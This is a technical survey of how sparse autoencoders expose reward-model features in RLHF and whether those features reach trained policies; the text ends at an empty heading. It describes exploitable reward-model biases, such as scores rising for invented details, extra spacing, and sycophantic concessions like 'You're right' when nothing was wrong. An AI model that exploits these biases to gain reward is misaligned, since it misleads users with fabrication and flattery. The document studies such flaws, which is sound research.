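# Sparse-autoencoder features of language-model reward models and what becomes of them in the policies trained on those rewards

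## Reward models, tuned policies and sparse features

A reward model is a language model adapted to grade text instead of writing it. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers then train a second language model, the policy, to give answers that get higher scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the scores stand in for the choices of people who compared pairs of answers. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release and treats it as one of several stages in training current chatbots.

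People who pick one answer over another rarely record why. A reward model trained on their choices can therefore reward politeness, length or layout along with whatever the people had in mind, and a policy trained on its scores may produce answers with the same properties. Researchers have begun to look for such properties inside reward models with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Establishing whether these properties grow, shrink or never appear in the trained policy is harder.

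### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consist of triples: a prompt $x$, the answer $y_c$ that a person chose, and the answer $y_r$ that the person rejected. To turn choices into scores, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

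where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of 1.5 points means a chance of about 82% that a person picks the higher-scored answer.

The formula works wherever people compare things in pairs. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), for example, used it to rank kinds of chatbot apology. Users ranked apologies that explained the error first overall, and rote apologies last in every scenario. Such a survey gives one score to each item compared, whereas a reward model computes the score from the text itself, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

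Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

Only the difference between two scores enters this loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding to the score any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A reward-model feature can therefore matter only if its activity differs between two answers to the same prompt. A feature that adds two points to every answer to a medical question, for example, affects neither which answer wins nor what the policy learns to write.

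To build the network, developers take an existing language model and replace its output layer, which would normally give a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), with a layer that gives a single number. The rest of the architecture stays. At the last token of the answer the network's final layer holds a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a paper on a software library for studying reward models, writes the score as

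$$r = w_r \cdot h + b_r.$$

The weight vector $w_r$ is the reward direction. The score rises as $h$ moves along it and does not change when $h$ moves at right angles to it. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released reward model, both vectors have 4,096 entries. ArmoRM, another open model, has no single reward direction because it computes 19 separate scores and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt. Nadaf's library uses the average of the 19 instead.

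### Training the policy on the score

The policy, written $\pi$, starts out as a language model that can already follow instructions. Reward training then seeks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the same model before reward training. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

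In practice, the training program subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the score of each sampled answer. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference policy to write a certain answer. The penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.23 points, which is small if an apology adds 1.5 points to the score. The objective has a closed-form solution, so one can calculate in advance how far a rewarded property should spread.

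As Lambert explains, the score normally covers the whole answer, so it doesn't show which words raised it. If an answer opens with an apology and scores well because it is correct, training on that score makes the apology more likely too.

### Splitting the hidden state into features

The entries of a hidden state seldom mean anything to a human reader one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separately trained network that rewrites the hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, define the version that the main reward-model studies use:

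$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

The encoder $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ computes one number for each entry in the dictionary. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. The resulting vector $z$ holds the activation strength of each feature, and the decoder $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ holds the features' directions, one column $d_i$ per feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$. Older SAEs had no fixed $k$ and instead penalised the total activation, which, as Gao and colleagues point out, also pushes every activation toward zero. In *SAFER*, for example, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on reward models built from Llama 3.2, with 64 features active at a time.

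Putting the reconstruction into the formula for the score gives

$$r = \sum_i z_i\,(w_r \cdot d_i) \;+\; w_r \cdot b_{\mathrm{pre}} \;+\; b_r \;+\; w_r \cdot (h - \hat h).$$

The product $w_r \cdot d_i$ is the reward weight of feature $i$, the number of points it adds per unit of activation. With a reward weight of 0.5 and an activation of 3, a feature adds 1.5 points. The last term is the part of the score that the dictionary misses. SAE training gives the reward direction no extra weight, so a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that this term is small. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-4. Their dictionary of 16 million features reached 98.2% on a common measure of fidelity, but when they replaced the real activations with the reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of its compute.

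The sum is also valid only for an SAE that works on the final hidden state. The SAFER dictionary sits three quarters of the way through the network, and the remaining layers transform its features before the reward direction is applied. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed every layer above the SAE, attached a new output layer to the feature activations, and trained the shortened model on preference pairs. Its score is exactly a weighted sum of features, but this decomposition explains only the rebuilt model, not ordinary reward models.

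Training gives each feature an index number but no name. To name a feature, researchers collect passages on which it is active and have a language model write a description of it. They then test the description by giving it to a judge model along with new text, and having the judge predict from these alone whether the feature is active there. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) scores a description by the share of these predictions that are correct. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which two language models each write descriptions and test the other's. The test includes random passages as well as passages on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active.

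Those harder passages are needed because a description can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description covering every instance of "stop" scored highly. Names of reward-model features may have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues present a feature that GPT-4o labelled as calculations and programming, but two of the three excerpts they print for it end in a boxed final answer, so "gives a boxed answer" could also fit. Anyone who used a wrong name to look for the property in a policy's text would count the wrong thing.

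Attribution estimates how much a feature contributes to the score without changing the computation; the simplest example is the product $z_i\,(w_r \cdot d_i)$. Ablation means removing the feature's contribution from the activations and running the model again to see what changes. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of robot-control models, gives a method that, for a single feature, amounts to replacing $h$ with $h - z_i d_i$. This leaves in place everything the dictionary failed to capture. Attribution and ablation must agree at the final hidden state, because the score is linear there. They can differ in earlier layers, because later layers respond to the change.

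### The chain from reward to policy

To claim that a feature of the reward model shaped a policy is to claim three things:

1. The feature raises or lowers the score.
2. Training on the score changes how often the policy's text shows the property that the feature stands for.
3. The policy's own internal activity changes to match.

Suppose a reward model gives 1.5 extra points to answers that contain an apology. The simplest way to check what happens after training is to compare how often the reference policy and the trained policy apologise. If the share of answers with an apology rises from 5% to 40%, training has amplified apologies in the text. If the share falls, training has suppressed them, and if neither policy ever apologises, they are absent. This outcome is the feature's text-level fate, and anyone who can sample answers from both policies can measure it.

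The internal fate concerns whether the policy network contains a feature, such as one for apologising, and whether that feature is more active after training than before. An internal feature can also be called amplified, suppressed or absent, as long as it is clear that the word describes the network and not the text. The two fates can differ. A policy could apologise eight times as often with its apology feature no stronger than before on the same passages, because training altered only the later layers that turn the feature into words. The feature could also become more active without the policy apologising more often, if some other change prevents the policy from producing the words. "Absent" is a weaker finding for internals than for text, since a dictionary may lack an entry for something that the policy represents in another form.

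Training can make a behavior rarer in the policy's text even when the feature for that behavior has a positive reward weight. For example, suppose most of the policy's apologies come in refusals, and refusals score badly for other reasons. Training that reduces refusals can then reduce apologies too, even though the apology feature raises the score.

Most published work studies features in either reward models or tuned policies, without connecting the two. In *SAFER*, Shi and colleagues compared feature activations in chosen and rejected answers, used the result to alter the preference data, and tested the reward models they retrained on it. This provides evidence about features and scores, but the study involved no policy. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several models at once, to compare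 a base model with versions tuned from it. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a model trained to call external software. Both describe changes inside policies without tracing them to features of a reward model. Nadaf raises that connection as an open question, asking whether a reward model edited to stop rewarding verbosity would produce a less verbose policy.

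Some widely used training methods have no separate learned reward model, so findings about them only partly apply here. With rule-based rewards, which Lambert calls verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code works. This check produces no hidden states for a sparse autoencoder to decompose. Studies of policies trained this way can still show how reinforcement learning changes a network's internals.

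Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Its reward is only implicit, given by $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the same answer. Researchers can study how the preference data changed the policy, but there is no reward direction onto which they can project a feature.

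Developers often combine these methods when they train a chatbot. According to Lambert's summary, the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences. Comparing such a model with its starting point can show that a feature changed, but not which reward changed it.

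## Finding the features that drive a reward model's score

A dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, and most have little or no effect on the score of any particular answer. To find the ones that matter, a researcher chooses a layer and a token position, trains an SAE there or uses an existing one, ranks the features by their effect on the score, and names those at the top. The researcher chooses the layer first because it limits which ways of ranking the features are possible.

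### Choosing a layer, a token position and a dictionary

If the SAE is applied to the final hidden state at the answer's last token, a researcher can calculate each feature's effect on the score directly. In earlier layers, much of the information is still at the tokens it came from. For example, when an answer opens with an apology, the middle layers may represent the apology at the first sentence's tokens, and later layers then copy that information to the last token. A researcher studying a middle layer therefore has to apply the SAE at every token or miss the information that hasn't yet reached the last one.

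Researchers often train SAEs on middle layers because the early layers of a language model mostly assemble words from fragments, and the late ones prepare the prediction of the next token. Zhang and colleagues placed their SAE halfway up the network for this reason. They trained it only on the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because they wanted features that describe whole passages instead of single words.

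Reusing an existing SAE takes less compute than training a new one. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections trained on ordinary language models. This works if reward training leaves the model's concepts mostly unchanged. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, suspect that it does, since a reward model starts from a network that has already learned most of what it needs, but they call this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. If reward training does create or rotate directions, a reused SAE will miss them, and its features will explain less of the score.

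### The score as a sum over features

To see how large that part is, take the decomposition of the score given earlier and write $e$ for the reconstruction error $h - \hat h$. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the constant terms cancel:

$$r_A - r_B = \sum_i \big(z_i^A - z_i^B\big)(w_r \cdot d_i) \;+\; w_r \cdot (e_A - e_B).$$

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. Answer A is "Thank you for asking. It's Canberra." Answer B is "I don't know for certain, but I think it's probably Sydney." Four invented features differ between them:

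| Feature | Reward weight | Activation in A | Activation in B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | +0.40 | 5 | 3 | +0.8 |
| "Thank you" | +0.25 | 2 | 0 | +0.5 |
| "I don't know" | −0.60 | 0 | 2 | +1.2 |
| Short sentences | 0.00 | 4 | 0 | 0.0 |

The features give A a lead of 2.5 points. If the reward model's actual scores are 3.3 and 0.2, the full lead is 3.1 points, so the dictionary accounts for about 81% of it and the remaining 0.6 points come from reconstruction error. This percentage is a better test of a dictionary for this purpose than its overall reconstruction error, because only errors along the reward direction affect it.

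Many language models, including the Llama family, rescale the final hidden state before the output layer. If the SAE reads the vector before this rescaling, the sum of feature contributions is no longer exact, because each contribution also depends on the length of the whole vector, and so on every other active feature.

Further down, no fixed weight describes a feature's effect. The nearest equivalent is a linear approximation:

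$$r(h) - r(h - z_i d_i) \;\approx\; z_i\,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_h r\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h r$ gives the direction in which a small change to $h$ raises the score fastest. It replaces the reward direction, but it changes from text to text. For example, a feature for web addresses might lower the score of a casual reply and raise that of an answer to someone who asked for sources. The average of such effects over many texts may describe none of them well.

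### Three ways to rank features

Ranking by reward weight takes one matrix multiplication and no text, so it can flag a feature that is not active in any answer in the researcher's sample, which the other two rankings cannot. But the weight does not measure how often or how strongly a feature is active. A feature with a weight of 2 would top the list even if it were active in only one answer in a million. The ranking also needs an SAE at the output layer.

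A second ranking compares the answers that people chose with the ones they rejected. Liu and colleagues take the share of chosen answers in which a feature is active and subtract the share of rejected answers in which it is active. A feature active in 30% of chosen and 10% of rejected answers gets 0.20. SAFER also ranks features by how much their activation differs between the two groups. The method works at any layer, but it doesn't use the reward model's score, so a feature can rank high just because it happens to accompany good answers. In the invented example, the feature for short sentences has the largest difference in activation and no effect on the score.

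Sorting the answers by reward instead of by human choice does not remove the problem. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) divided pieces of mathematical reasoning from reinforcement-learning runs into high-reward and low-reward groups and trained an SAE on both. Its features separated the groups well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 is best, while a generic SAE trained without the reward scored 0.01. Controls showed that most of the separation came from whether the text had the form of a completed solution, and the researchers do not claim to have isolated good reasoning.

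The third method estimates each feature's effect on the score, then tests the features with the largest estimates. Attribution patching applies the linear approximation above to every feature at every token, using one forward and one backward pass for the whole dictionary. The estimate can be poor when the score doesn't change linearly with a feature's strength, for example when the feature matters only up to a certain strength. Averaging the gradient over several strengths between zero and the real activation improves the estimate but takes more computation. The researcher then ablates the top candidates one at a time and records how the score changes. Nadaf's *reward-lens* paper compares attribution with such interventions.

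In the invented example, attribution would rank "I don't know" first, at 1.2 points, and short sentences last. Attribution followed by ablation is the only one of the three methods that both works in the middle of the network and measures an effect on the score. Its results depend on the texts used, so a feature that matters only in legal advice will not be found in a sample of trivia questions.

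### Features of a GPT-J preference model

In 2024, Riggs and Brinkmann applied this third method to an openly released reward model built on GPT-J, a language model with roughly 7 billion parameters. They call it a preference model, an older name for a reward model. It was trained on Anthropic's HH dataset, about 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Brinkmann trained six SAEs, on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, with about 32,000 features each, using 125 million tokens of web pages and HH conversations. None of these layers feeds directly into the output layer, so the features could not be ranked by reward weight.

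To find texts where some feature must affect the score, they scored the dataset and kept the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gap between the chosen and rejected answers. They ran attribution patching with gradients at four strengths, took the 300 features with the largest estimated effects in a dictionary, and ablated each one. Ablating all 32,000 would have taken about a hundred times as much compute. They then tried to exploit their findings by writing answers that contained a feature's apparent trigger and checking whether the score moved as expected.

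One feature was active on "I don't know". Removing it raised the score of one answer in the dataset from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the other answer's score in the pair unchanged, because the feature was inactive there. In a written test, "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than both the statement that Paris is the capital of France and a joke about the user's mother. Removing the feature raised the score of every text on which it was active, but the feature did not account for the whole difference. The test answers also differed in punctuation, which affected the scores.

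Repetition lowered the score too. When an assistant gave the same answer twice, ablating the feature for repeated text recovered only some of the loss. Riggs searched for other candidates and found a second feature, active on the punctuation after repeated text. In one example, ablating both gave most of the answers similar scores. The directions of the two features had a cosine similarity of 0.14, compared with a typical value of 0.016 for random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. Averaged over five questions and four paraphrases, the ablation had a large effect on exact repeats, a small one on paraphrases and none on answers without repetition. A gap in score remained even after Riggs removed the next few candidates.

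Separate features lowered the reward model's score for different fragments of a web address, such as the "://" after "https" and the slash after ".com". Made-up addresses scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris, and ablating the five strongest web-address features did not close the gap.

Riggs and Brinkmann found that polite phrases raised the reward model's score. A correct answer about the capital of France scored higher when they added "Thank you. No problem!" to it. Four features were involved: one each for the thanks, the reply to it, the word "problem" in that reply, and the punctuation after "thank you". Ablating them brought the score back to that of the plain answer when it was worded "The capital of France is Paris". With "France's capital is Paris", the ablation lowered the score a lot, but not all the way. Answers in which the assistant conceded that the user was right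 and it was wrong also scored higher, even when there was nothing to concede, as with questions about *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Ablating three features, one for "I stand corrected" and two for "You're right", removed part of that gain.

These edits show that the features identified phrases that affect the score. But the ablations removed only part of each effect, so it remains unclear how much of it depends on the named features. An SAE often splits one concept across several features, so ablating one may leave near-duplicates active. Later layers may also respond to any one of several signals, so removing one may change little even if removing all of them would change a lot. The score can also depend on information the SAE failed to capture. Any of these would leave part of the score gap in place after ablation, so they can't be distinguished from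 the ablation results alone.

Riggs could not raise or lower a score using several features that were active on film titles and the names of famous people. He later suspected that they responded to items in a list. The SAEs for later layers were harder to interpret and reconstructed the hidden states less well. At layer 20 the reconstruction pointed in nearly the right direction but had a very large error. This is a problem for the method because reward weights become exact only at the end of the network. Riggs suggested that the reason may be that late hidden states in a reward model are not sums of a few features.

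The test prompts were all shorter than 100 tokens and each covered a single exchange, so the tricks may not work in longer conversations. Many other features Riggs looked at seemed sensible, including some for grammar and for staying on topic. He described in detail only the features he found interesting enough to build prompts around, so they are not a fair sample of what the model had learned.

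### Could one find the same things by reading?

One commenter on the post asked whether the SAEs had been necessary, since a researcher could read high-scoring answers, notice that they tend to be long or to contain "thank you", and test the idea by editing an answer. According to the commenter, AI companies already do this, and it is how they found that reward models favour length. Riggs replied that features suggest hypotheses and show what else an edit has changed. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test for length may also delete the final full stop, which may also affect the score. A list of reward-relevant features could reveal this. The argument is good, but Riggs and Brinkmann had not run the comparison, and they listed a baseline among the things still to do.

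Another commenter counted strings in the training data. The beginning of a web address appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the chosen answer in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. The reward model's penalty on web addresses therefore has a clear source in the data, which a simple count could have revealed. The counts for "I don't know" are much closer to even, and one could hardly have predicted such a low score from them.

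The same commenter suggested that the reward model may judge crudely only on odd, hand-written answers, and more carefully on text that a chatbot would produce. Riggs agreed that this probably explains the "Thank you. No problem!" case, because he thought no assistant in the dataset said both halves itself. If so, a policy that starts out writing ordinary answers might seldom produce the phrase during training.

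By 2026, language models could do the reading. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, gave a language model sets of answers with their scores and asked it which attributes the high-scoring answers shared. For each proposed attribute $A$, another model rewrote answers so that they had the attribute or lacked it, with as few other changes as possible. The strength of the bias is the average difference in score:

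$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\,\big].$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same pairs. An attribute counted as a bias if the reward model preferred answers with it and the judge preferred answers without it. The program kept the best candidates, used a language model to generate variations on them, and repeated the process.

The researchers ran this search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time, with prompts on 20 topics. Seventeen candidates from seven topics survived the filters, and ten of those held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. In answers about politics, the reward model gave higher scores to text with three spaces between words than to text with one. The search had first tried spelling mistakes, which lowered the score, then repeated words, which lowered it more, and then extra spacing, which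 raised it by 0.91 points. For questions about events that had never happened, one candidate was that quotations attributed to a named official raised the score. The researchers then tested a broader description, invented details of any kind, and found an increase of about 2.5 points. The judge preferred the answers with invented details in only 16% of comparisons.

Some biases depended on the topic. The reward model scored lists higher in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts, so an average would have hidden this bias. An SAE feature's average effect on the score can also hide an effect limited to certain topics.

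To test what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model, such as a preference for answers that begin with "Sure" or "Certainly". When a fair share of the sampled answers had the attribute and a fair share did not, the language model found the planted bias even with a lot of noise added to the scores. It did worse when nearly all or nearly none had it, so the search has trouble with properties that the sampled models rarely produce. Ranking features by reward weight does not, in principle, have this limit.

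Wang and colleagues also tried to find undesirable SAE features that raise the reward. They report that these first attempts were less fruitful than their search, though they still consider the approach viable. They give no figures for the SAE attempts, so this is weak evidence about which method works better. Still, the commenter's objection looks stronger now than in 2024. For someone who only wants a list of flaws in a reward model, reading at scale works, needs no access to the network's internals, and yields descriptions to look for in a policy's text. An SAE feature also gives researchers a direction inside the network, which they can remove from the reward or compare with directions in the policy. Both methods find what the reward model prefers, but Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn some of these biases, because text that shows them can be very unlikely under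 the reference policy.

### Reward models built from features

Ablations that close only part of a gap are a problem when one explains an existing reward model after the fact. One way around it is to build a model whose score consists of nothing but features. Zhang and colleagues did this with the shortened model described earlier, which they call SARM and built from Llama 3. Its score is

$$r = \sum_i z_i\, w_i.$$

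Here $w_i$ is a number learned for each feature during reward training, no longer computed from the feature's direction, and the sum gives the score exactly. The SAE was trained on about a billion tokens of web pages. Its dictionary has 16 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, and the number of features that can be active at once is about 5% of the number of dimensions. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the output layer and all the layers below the encoder on 80,000 preference pairs.

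GPT-4o named the features and rated the consistency of each from 1 to 5. Features named for ethical considerations and for calculation got positive weights, while those for harmful advice and for offensive language got negative ones. These signs are plausible, but some of the names are less so. The first example printed for "ethical considerations" is a closing line that invites the user to ask further questions, and the appendix by Zhang and colleagues includes a similar line among the examples for "guidance and support". Both features may respond partly to friendly endings. A sentence about reusable code, given in the appendix as an example of "general advice", also illustrates "calculations and programming".

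Because the score is a plain sum, changing one weight can change a preference. Zhang and colleagues chose the feature whose activity best matched the safer answer in a set of safety comparisons and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, the scores of good answers to safety prompts rose, while the scores of all other answers, including bad answers to the same prompts, stayed about the same. The formula already implies that scores would change, but the experiment also shows that the feature was active mainly on good answers to safety prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested one feature and reported a shift in the distribution of scores, but not how many comparisons changed their outcome.

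RewardBench 2 also tests whether a reward model scores the best of several answers highest. A 4.3-billion-parameter version of SARM, cut down from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 73.6. The best conventional model in the comparison, with 27 billion parameters, scored 72.5, and GPT-4.1, used as a judge, scored 72.3. Smaller versions of SARM built from a 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.5 and 64.2. The large version scored 71.5 when its SAE was trained on every token instead of on sentence endings, and still scored 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the trained encoder.

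Zhang and colleagues take the drop of about five points as evidence that SARM relies on the SAE's structure, and to some extent it must. But most of the performance survived without a meaningful dictionary, so the retrained layers below can evidently adapt to whatever is above them, and they could do the same with a real SAE. The encoder stays fixed, but its inputs change during reward training, and a feature that once represented courtesy could come to represent something else that predicts preferences. GPT-4o named the features after this training, so the names at least describe the finished model. Reusing the original SAE's labels would be unsafe because nobody has checked whether the features still mean what they did before.

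In the 3-billion-parameter model, SAEs at layers 14, 21 and 28 gave similar benchmark scores (62.5, 64.2 and 62.9), even though Riggs and Brinkmann had trouble with late layers. An SAE at layer 7 scored only 36.2. Doubling the size of the dictionary, or allowing a third as many active features, changed the score by less than a point. The scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the late features were any easier to interpret.

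Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on SARM's scores. SARM would suit such an experiment well, because each feature affects the score by a known amount and one can switch off any feature by setting its weight to zero.

Liu and colleagues used their reward model, SparseRM, in training policies. From an existing SAE, they selected the 128 features that were more often active in chosen than in rejected answers by the largest margin, and the 128 for which the reverse was true. They kept the language model frozen, projected its hidden state onto these 256 directions, and trained a small network to turn the projections into a score. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, SparseRM picked the better answer 94.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a version that used random directions and 94.7% for one that used the whole hidden state. The selected features evidently hold information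 about preferences, but so does almost any large set of directions in that layer.

The policy generated pairs of better and worse answers, and was trained by direct preference optimisation on the pairs that SparseRM ranked the same way. After up to five rounds, the policy based on Gemma-2-9B preferred the safer answer in 79.9% of test pairs, compared with 78.1% without filtering and 78.7% when the reward model that used the whole hidden state filtered the pairs. SparseRM influenced the policy only through the choice of training pairs. The experiment measured only overall safety and truthfulness, so it does not show whether any of the 256 features became more or less common in the policy's text.

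SARM and SparseRM are both new reward models. *SteerRM* (2026) instead suppresses features for formatting inside existing reward models, without retraining them.

### Features of the preference data

Researchers can also apply an SAE to the human choices from which a reward model learns. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called WIMHF, which does not use a reward model's hidden states. It computes a text embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text's meaning, for each of the two answers in a pair and subtracts one embedding from the other. A small SAE then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model names each feature, and the researchers keep a name only if it predicts on new pairs which answer has more of the property. A regression then estimates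 how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with the difference in length held constant.

Across seven datasets, these few features predicted human choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data reached 0.766. By the researchers' calculation, the features capture 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, and 84% of what one can predict from the full embeddings. In one dataset, some annotators had written down their reasons. At least one active feature matched the reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

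The estimated preferences differ sharply between datasets. On LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raise it by 19. Jokes help on Reddit but hurt in the HH dataset, where expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question also lowers the chance of winning by 14 points. This agrees with the "I don't know" feature that Riggs and Brinkmann found, using a different method, in a reward model trained on HH. The embedding-based features did better here than counting the exact phrase, which had shown only a slight preference against it.

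Features found this way describe what a reward model could learn from the data, not what a given model has learned. Movva and colleagues also note that their estimates are correlations, and that a model can pick up a property even if it didn't influence the annotators. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that mention environmental sustainability do 34 points worse. The researchers attribute this to prompts where the topic was irrelevant rather than to the annotators' politics, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves on the political left or in the centre. A reward model could still learn to score answers lower for mentioning the topic, even where it is relevant.

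The researchers directly tested how one feature of preference data affects a reward model. On LMArena, people often preferred answers that complied with harmful requests to answers that refused them. A reward model trained on this data picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, and its results on the other parts of the benchmark stayed within the margin of error. The study shows that a feature found in preference data can change what a reward model learns, but the researchers did not train a policy with either version of the reward model.

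## Testing whether a feature causes the score

Removing a feature may change the score much more or much less than a researcher would expect from its attribution rank, and removing a top-ranked feature may not change the score at all. The effect of removal matters more for tracing a feature into a policy, because the policy is trained on the score, not on an estimate of what produced it.

### Why attribution and removal disagree

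Later layers can make up for a missing feature. Suppose a feature for apologies in layer 20 adds 1.5 points directly along the reward direction, and another feature carries the same information. If the apology feature is removed, a later layer may use the duplicate to add 1.2 points, so the score falls by only 0.3 points. Removing a feature can also change the score by more than the feature's direct contribution. An early feature may add nothing along the reward direction, yet later layers may need it to represent the answer's meaning.

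Another cause is the rescaling of the final hidden state in models such as Llama. It divides the vector by a measure of its length, so that, leaving out constants, the score is proportional to

$$\frac{w_r \cdot h}{\|h\|}.$$

Removing a feature with a reward weight of zero can still change the score if the hidden state is normalized before scoring. For example, a hidden state might have a component of length 3 along the reward direction and a perpendicular component of length 4 that comes entirely from one such feature. The whole vector has length 5, so normalization reduces the component along the reward direction to 3/5. Without the feature, the vector has length 3 and the normalized component is 1. Removing a feature with zero attribution has therefore raised the score by two thirds. The effect is usually smaller because dozens of features are active at once, and a single one rarely makes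 up so much of the vector.

Many researchers ablate a feature by setting it to zero and replacing the hidden state with what the decoder builds from the remaining features. This also deletes everything the dictionary failed to capture, so reconstruction error can change the score too. *SteerRM* measured this error's effect in a Skywork reward model by replacing the hidden state with its reconstruction without removing any feature. In each of the first ten layers, this moved the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average. In later layers the change was erratic. A feature's effect of half a point would be hard to distinguish from changes this large. Subtracting only $z_i d_i$ from the original hidden state avoids the problem, as does comparing the ablation with a run that uses the full reconstruction.

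### Four checks

The first test is ablation, in which the researcher removes the feature at every token where it is active and records how the scores of both answers to a prompt change. Both are needed because only the difference between the scores matters. Replacing the activation with a typical value is safer than setting it to zero, which can produce a hidden state that never occurs in normal use, for example when the feature is active in nearly every text.

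The reverse experiment adds $\alpha d_i$ to answers on which the feature is inactive, for several values of $\alpha$. If the feature raises the score, the score should rise with $\alpha$ while $\alpha$ stays within the range of natural activations. A linear rise is weak evidence on its own, because almost any smooth function looks linear over a short range, and any vector that points partly along the reward direction will raise the score when added near the output.

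Neither experiment changes the text, so neither shows that the feature stands for the property in its name. For that, one needs two versions of an answer that differ only in the property. Let $G$ be the gap between their scores, and $G_{-i}$ the gap after ablating feature $i$ in both:

$$G = r(x, y_{\text{with}}) - r(x, y_{\text{without}}), \qquad S_i = 1 - \frac{G_{-i}}{G}.$$

$S_i$ is the fraction of the score gap that ablating the feature removes. Suppose an apology raises an answer's score from 2.5 to 4.0, and ablating the apology feature changes the scores to 2.5 and 3.1. The gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.6, so $S_i$ is 60%. If the ablation instead lowered both scores by 0.9, the gap would stay at 1.5 and $S_i$ would be zero, even though the apologetic answer's score would still fall to 3.1. Riggs and Brinkmann's ablations usually closed only part of such gaps, so a value well below 100%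 would not be surprising.

Finally, the researcher repeats the procedure with random features that are active about as often and as strongly as the candidate. If removing these shrinks the gap just as much, the effect comes from disturbing the network in general. A candidate that matters no more than the random features would still beat 99 of them about once in a hundred tries. Testing 300 such candidates would therefore produce about three false positives, so the researcher has to confirm any candidate that passes on new prompts.

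### Attribution against patching in two reward models

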